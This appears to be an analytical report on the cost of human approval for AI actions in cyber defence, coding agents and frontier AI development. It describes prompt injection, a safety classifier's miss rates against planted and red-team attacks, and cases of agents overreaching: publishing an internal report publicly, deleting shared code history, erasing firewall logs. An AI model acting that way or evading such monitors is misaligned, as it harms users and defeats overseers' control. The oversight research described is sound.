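The 2026 average was still 2.4 days, from only 44 flaws, so it is doubtful that attackers had passed the one-day mark by then. The recent figures are also bound to be too low, because they leave out flaws that attackers have yet to use. A 2025 flaw first used in 2027 will raise the 2025 average, but it isn't in the data yet. Even if attackers had become no faster since 2018, the 2025 median could not have reached 771 days, because only 495 days had passed. The missing flaws explain much less of the fall from 68 days for flaws from 2022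 to 5.3 days for those from 2023, since attackers had more than two years to use flaws from either year.

The dates are another problem. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique by a specialist who works on a rival commercial database, points out that the government database often lists a flaw after it has become public. If a company announces a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the database lists it on 10 March, the tracker records an attack five days before disclosure. For 2024, the critic's database has 89 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, while the tracker had 320. Few people kept systematic records of attacks in 2018, which makes the early delays look longer than they were. The one-minute projection has the same faults, because it comes from an exponential curve that the tracker fits to its data.

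Google's figures show a smaller fall. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from the release of a patch, the software maker's fix, to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch was available. Approving patches faster does not protect the first victims of such attacks, but it can protect organisations that the attackers reach later.

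### How long organisations take to install a fix

Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition included more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), it found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already used in attacks, down from 38%. The two medians may not be strictly comparable, because SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* gives the 32 days as the figure for internet-facing devices only.

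The Cipher Brief essay raises the concern that AI tools will write a patch within minutes and then wait for a person to review it. At present, that review is a small part of the delay. If approval takes one of the 43 days, removing it saves about 2% of the time. The rest is spent finding the affected machines, agreeing when to restart them and testing the patch, or waiting for someone to start. AI could save weeks by doing that work, even if a person still approved each patch. Approval would then become the slow step, as in the faster versions of cancer research.

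### From a break-in to its spread

The US security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long attackers take to move from the first computer they break into to another one. Criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if customers feel rushed.

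Some criminal groups break in and then pass their access to another group, which may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the drop is because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst who sees a minor alert can therefore no longer count on having hours to look into it.

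But Mandiant also found that attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. After two weeks, another 15 minutes for approval makes little difference. Fast automatic responses help mainly when software detects the attack in its first minutes, so better detection has to come first. Kutscher says that most successful break-ins still resulted from human and organisational failures, and he does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI.

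### Which responses are easy to undo

At its mildest, defensive software raises an alert, which a person can dismiss. It can also cut a computer off from the network until someone reconnects it. Blocking an account is just as quick to reverse, but it shuts a person out of many services at once, and if that person is an administrator, nobody else may be able to unblock it. Patching a live system is the hardest to undo, because a bad patch can damage data in ways that removing the patch doesn't repair.

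Suppose an analyst who earns $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a proposed action. The check costs $25 and cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%. The table applies the break-even rule, with harm figures invented for illustration.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Review saves | Delay cost at which acting without approval pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | $5 | $0.40 | None needed |
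| Isolate one laptop | $100 | $8 | None needed |
| Block an account | $1,000 | $80 | $220 an hour |
| Patch a live payment system | $500,000 | $40,000 | $159,900 an hour |

The harm from a reversible mistake is roughly the loss per hour multiplied by the hours until someone undoes it. For one laptop, that harm is so small that having an analyst check the response first would cost more in pay than it saved, so automation is worthwhile even when there is no hurry. Only an emergency justifies skipping that check for a company's payment system.

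A reversible action can also allow time to review an irreversible one. Suppose attackers are about to use a flaw in the payment system, and each hour without the patch costs $200,000 in expected losses. The 15-minute check would cost $50,000 and save $40,000, so the company should patch without review. But if its software can first block outside access to the faulty part, and this removes 90% of the risk at little cost to the business, the delay cost falls to $20,000 an hour. The check then costs about $5,000 and still saves $40,000, so the company should review the patch first.

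These figures are based on mistakes that happen by accident and one at a time, but attackers can cause mistakes deliberately. They can make an executive's account look suspicious so that the defender's software locks the executive out. A faulty rule can also cause many mistakes at once. Wrongly isolating one laptop costs $100, but isolating 50,000 could stop a whole company and overwhelm the people who have to reconnect them.

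### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

A faulty CrowdStrike update made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

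The update contained pattern-matching rules written by engineers, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from its product's AI. The software was not an AI agent, but the company had skipped a short wait to save time, and people who use AI for defence face the same choice.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that updates reached customers in two ways. New versions of the sensor, the program on each customer's computer, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules skipped these stages because they were meant to respond to new threats at "operational speed". iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* reports that customers had no control over these rules, so their computers applied them at once.

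CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how the fault got through.

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first few live rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in that field.
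4. An automatic checker approved both rules because it expected the sensor to supply 21 values.
5. The sensor tried to read the missing value and went outside its permitted memory. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. The company could therefore reverse the update much more easily than the people who received it could.

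The checker failed because it relied on the same false assumption as the rules it was checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this weakness when AI checks AI. A person approving the update would probably have missed the fault too, because the rule looked valid. Testing the update on real computers would have exposed the fault quickly, since a sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of event.

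In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small group first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Getting the rules to the other 99% an hour later would probably have done little harm, because the release was part of regular operations and was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods.

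Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes the computers that install it, at a cost of $500 per computer. Skipping the trial then costs an average of 5 cents per computer for each update, so an hour's trial is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. The delay might cost more when an attack is already spreading. The supplier could then shorten the trial to a few minutes, which would still catch a fault that crashes computers almost immediately. But much of the 5 cents is a loss to people other than the supplier, which the supplier may leave out of its calculation.

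Afterwards, CrowdStrike prevented a repeat of the crash by correcting the number of values and stopping the sensor from reading beyond them. It also began to test every new rule, release rules in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the new tests and additional release stages were in place by 6 August, less than three weeks after the outage. Staged releases also limit the damage from faults that nobody has foreseen.

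### What official bodies would let AI do without approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to limit AI's autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Under this advice, AI can sort alerts, carry out prepared responses to several incidents at once and start some repairs. A person should approve high-impact actions and any that are destructive or irreversible, such as restoring a system or returning its data to an earlier version.

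On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It calls for human approval where errors could do serious harm, such as when an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

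The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. Requiring approval for each patch would not necessarily prevent this, but the agencies also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The delay does almost no harm, because deleting a log is rarely urgent.

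The Australian agency kept to this position after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. It said agents could be a "force multiplier" for defenders, but repeated that organisations should keep approval points for riskier actions and be able to reverse what an agent does (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

All of this is advice. There is no good independent survey of what organisations actually let AI do without approval, and most of the figures come from companies that sell the tools.

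The advice is also unclear about the most urgent actions, such as isolating a computer. The Australian agency asks for human approval of "state-changing" actions, which would include isolation, but isolation can also be narrow, preapproved and reversible. If someone had to approve each case, the fastest attackers would already have moved on to other computers. An organisation could instead approve isolation in advance for some machines and not others. For example, it could let software isolate any office laptop but require a person's decision before the software disconnects a server that a hospital needs to treat patients.

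## Coding agents and the removal of approval prompts

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by reading and editing files and running commands. Developers can undo most of what it does because they keep earlier versions of their code, but they may be unable to restore a live database it deletes or take back a password it publishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve each command and file change. By August 2026, users were approving almost every request, and many had switched the requests off. That month, Anthropic made an AI reviewer the default on most individual and team plans.

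### What the interruptions cost

With manual approval, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for an answer before running it. The user can approve the command, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about similar ones. The main drawback, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), is that a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will soon stop to ask for approval.

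Reading an approval prompt takes seconds, but the agent may wait much longer for someone to notice it. Suppose a task takes the agent two hours and needs 30 approvals, one for every four minutes of work. A developer who stays at the screen adds only a few minutes to the task but gets little else done for two hours. If the developer does other work and checks every 20 minutes, the agent works for four minutes and then sits idle for 16, so the task takes ten hours. Without prompts, the task takes two hours and almost none of the developer's time.

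Most of this loss is absolute, since the developer loses the afternoon whatever other companies do. The companies that make coding agents might also lose customers if their tools interrupt people more often than competitors' tools do. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has one mode with automatic review and another with full access.

### How users had already reduced their own review

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

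Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

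The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, but only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and that each of their instructions set off about ten actions. This may explain the difference, since someone who knows what they want built can judge a plan but may have no opinion on a particular command used to build it.

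The 39% shows that people don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they also reject plans for reasons of taste.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default.

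Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt.

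Interruptions don't necessarily show that users are catching dangerous actions, though. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful command. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering.

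Long turns limit how much people can catch by watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, and a command that deletes a database may finish before someone watching can react.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses delay the work only when the agent is unsure, so they don't prevent mistakes it makes confidently.

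### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. According to the engineering post, the system sorts actions by how much harm they could do.

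1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
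4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the action again, reasons about it at length and makes a final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it to approve an action. It has to judge whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", Claude might delete copies of the code shared with colleagues. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

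Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code. In one case at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

Auto mode has since become the default more widely. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party manual updated on 12 November, lists some exceptions that still start with manual approval, including automated runs and a configuration for US health data. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Its published safety data cover only Claude Code, where developers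 can undo most mistakes, but mistakes such as emailing the wrong customer are harder to undo.

### The test with planted commands

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The table combines the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

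| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If a tester had also checked every command the classifier allowed, the total would have risen only to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

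The results also give a measure of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the rest. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of them.

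Anthropic ran the study and sells the product, which is a reason for caution, although the vendor recorded the answers. A more serious problem is that the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they may not have known what was normal in that environment. Developers at work would probably do better, since people check more carefully when errors have worse consequences. But even at three times the testers' rate, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

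The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier to classify than the ambiguous commands that arise in real work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, auto mode would have produced more such harm per session overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

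Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. None of the 720 attempts by the evaluation company Trajectory Labs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

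### What the classifier misses

The classifier does worse on real mistakes than on artificial ones. The engineering post reports that, in a test, it allowed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

| What the classifier reviewed | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
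| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before improvements | 12% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of those unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

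In most of the real failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user had said "clean up the PR", for instance, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code.)

Users know better than any classifier what they meant, so a developer who reads the command can catch the kind of mistake that the classifier tends to miss. People in the tester study had little chance to use this advantage because they weren't working on their own projects.

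False alarms are rare. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, and after a wrong block, Claude usually needs only one more attempt. Automatic review removes nearly all of the delay, so under the break-even rule even a fairly weak classifier can look better than waiting for a person to come back to the screen.

### Redesigning oversight around the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame weak oversight mainly on the design of the tools. People using an agent have to get their own work done while guarding against the agent's errors, and the agent produces more text than they can follow. They also lose practice at the work they are meant to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take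 over when it fails. Auto mode has a version of this problem, because it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, when the user may not have looked at a command for hours.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat attention as scarce and protect it. Their proposals include:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the related changes together
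- planting known errors, and giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or more training
- spreading high-stakes review over several people in shifts
- keeping review separate from anyone who benefits when the work goes through.

They also describe how poor review could make agents worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

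The paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, and there is no good test yet of the whole package on coding agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks alone would not be enough. If a break fully restored a tired tester's attention, the tester would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands, up from about 5%. Planted errors look more promising, because they give reviewers a reason to expect danger and show employers how much reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues accept that planting errors amounts to workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

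Some of their proposals fit well with auto mode, including clear limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks for things that don't need human judgement. Grouping related changes would also reduce the delay. In the earlier example, 30 prompts could become one review at the end, as long as the agent did nothing irreversible in the meantime.

Better displays may help less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company. Participants supervised a web-browsing agent, not a coding agent. In the first study, they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find,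 and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

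For the third study, the researchers built the list into a full display with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

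A study of 12 people can easily miss a real improvement, but the result is a reason not to judge a review screen by how fast or confident its users feel. The participants knew they were looking for errors and spent almost four minutes on each answer, yet they missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Careful human review may therefore catch fewer errors than people assume.

### More code than people can review

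If developers stop checking commands, their main chance to check the agent's work is when they review its pull requests. Some companies in Anthropic's announcement work this way. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents run overnight and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. This review can keep bad code out of a product, but it comes too late to prevent damage the agent does while running.

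Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests than others. People chose whether to use auto mode, so those who did may already have been more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at a software company who adopted AI tools early had been producing far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they adopted them.

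In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. To avoid a misleading comparison between adopters and others, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use.

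Company-wide, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The next table shows how review changed, with the early 2025 numbers of pull requests and reviewers each set to 100. The last three rows are calculated from the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
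|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89 | 211 |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests with a written human comment also fell, from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. With more people reviewing, the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, but nine times as many went through without any human review. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from 19%, and the company had begun to approve some automatically.

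This is more direct evidence for the claim by Catalini and colleagues that AI lowers the cost of doing work faster than the cost of checking it. It also shows how the cost of delay can lead a company to reduce supervision without deciding to abandon it. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so managers could see the output that slow review was holding back, but not the errors that review prevented.

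Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught few faults, or the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

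Developers disagree about how much code people should still review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers would keep human review only for selected concerns. A company could then use its limited review time on changes to payments or passwords and leave the rest to automatic checks.

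### Which human reviewer to compare with

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial safety improvement for people who bypass permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

It is better to judge a default setting against what people actually do. Suppose careful users catch 95% of dangerous commands and inattentive ones catch 5%. Manual approval would catch more than the classifier's 89% only if more than 93% of users were careful. Users bypass the checks in a quarter of sessions, and if those users make up a similar share of all users, the careful share cannot be that high.

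But an average across users can give too little weight to the few whose mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 5 developers in 100 run production systems, where a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as elsewhere, and they are the only careful ones. If each of the 100 meets one dangerous command, and a missed command on an ordinary system counts as 1 unit of harm, manual approval for everyone leads to about 340 units, auto mode for everyone to about 560, and auto mode for the 95 with manual approval for the 5 to about 260. Consistent with this, Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. With auto mode as the default, those users have to switch back to manual approval on their own.

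Mitchell and colleagues would object that users' present behaviour is partly a result of bad design, so a company should not build poor prompts and then cite people's inattention as a reason to remove them. A fairer test would compare the classifier with the best human review that a company could realistically provide. For example, the classifier's quick first stage could choose which actions a person reviews. The person would then see 8.5% of ordinary, harmless actions and all but 6.6% of the real overreaching ones. To match the full classifier, they would have to refuse 89% of the overreaching actions they saw. The tester study and the browser study provide no evidence that people would manage this, although developers who know what they asked for might come closer.

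Anthropic argues against laws that would require human approval of every action because, it says, they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company gains when customers leave its agents running, but its evidence supports that argument. The evidence doesn't support removing approval for the few irreversible actions. In the February study, these made up an estimated 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's interface for software developers. If the share is similar in Claude Code, where a typical session has about 40 actions, someone who approved only irreversible actions would see about one prompt every three sessions. So few prompts would cause little delay and make fatigue much less likely.

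## AI developers deciding whether to pause, supervise or proceed

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents in their own research and have to decide how closely people should watch those agents. They also have to decide whether to delay training or releasing a new model when they are unsure it is safe. Watching an agent takes staff time and computing power, while a delay can last weeks or months. For the company, the main drawback of both is that a rival can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

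### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
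4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both take every precaution, A wins and there is no disaster. But B could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, so A has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. The cuts end when A's safety reaches 0.3, which gives A a score of 0.5. B could only equal that by taking no precautions, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster. A still wins, as it would have with full safety, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero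 to 70%.

With enmity of 0.5, A can stop cutting safety at a level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. B could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but its average payoff would then be less than 0.3. Letting A win gives B 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B has no reason to cut further. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it can be more careful when its lead is bigger or its rival is friendlier.

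### More teams and more knowledge

The next table gives the chance of disaster as it stands before anyone knows the teams' capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 1. At that value, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by the same amount that a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
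|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

At the same enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two in all three columns. When nobody knows anything and enmity is 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5. Cutting it by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth 0.5, so the team would gain half a point. The cut would also make the team's AI one point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and that loss of half a point cancels the gain. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses them less, and they go down to 0.2.

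The risk also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react in either way.

The one exception to the rule about the number of teams is that extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

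Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers, so the percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. A real precaution may also slow work only slightly, or even save time by preventing an accident that would have stopped it.

### When firms can respond to each other

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research gradually raises the level of AI that the firms can build without danger. Once either firm goes above that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

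Two evenly matched firms can both pause without a binding agreement if they are only a little above the safe level. If they are far above it, they race, plausibly because the pause would have to last too long before safety research caught up. Racing at full speed from the start can also be stable, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

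This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues', but firms that wait until their models are far ahead of their safeguards may lose the chance to pause together.

The later work also disagrees with the earlier work about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slow pace. When firms choose only once, learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to hurry, but when they choose repeatedly, as in the yearly version of the two-firm game, each needs to see what the other is doing to keep to a slow pace. AI developers release new models every few months and watch each other's releases closely, so the repeated version probably fits them better. The two kinds of model agree more closely on the number of firms. The same paper reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and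 colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that omits that pledge.

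Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason against pausing alone. If one careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

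Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

- The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results.
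- Governments had acted slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. RAND considers security against the best-equipped state hackers "currently not possible".

Unclear tests and missing safeguards could just as well be reasons to wait. A developer with no rivals could hold back its next model until the laboratory study finished or the security improved. Competition means that waiting risks letting others get ahead, so the cost of delay mattered even when developers didn't give it as a reason.

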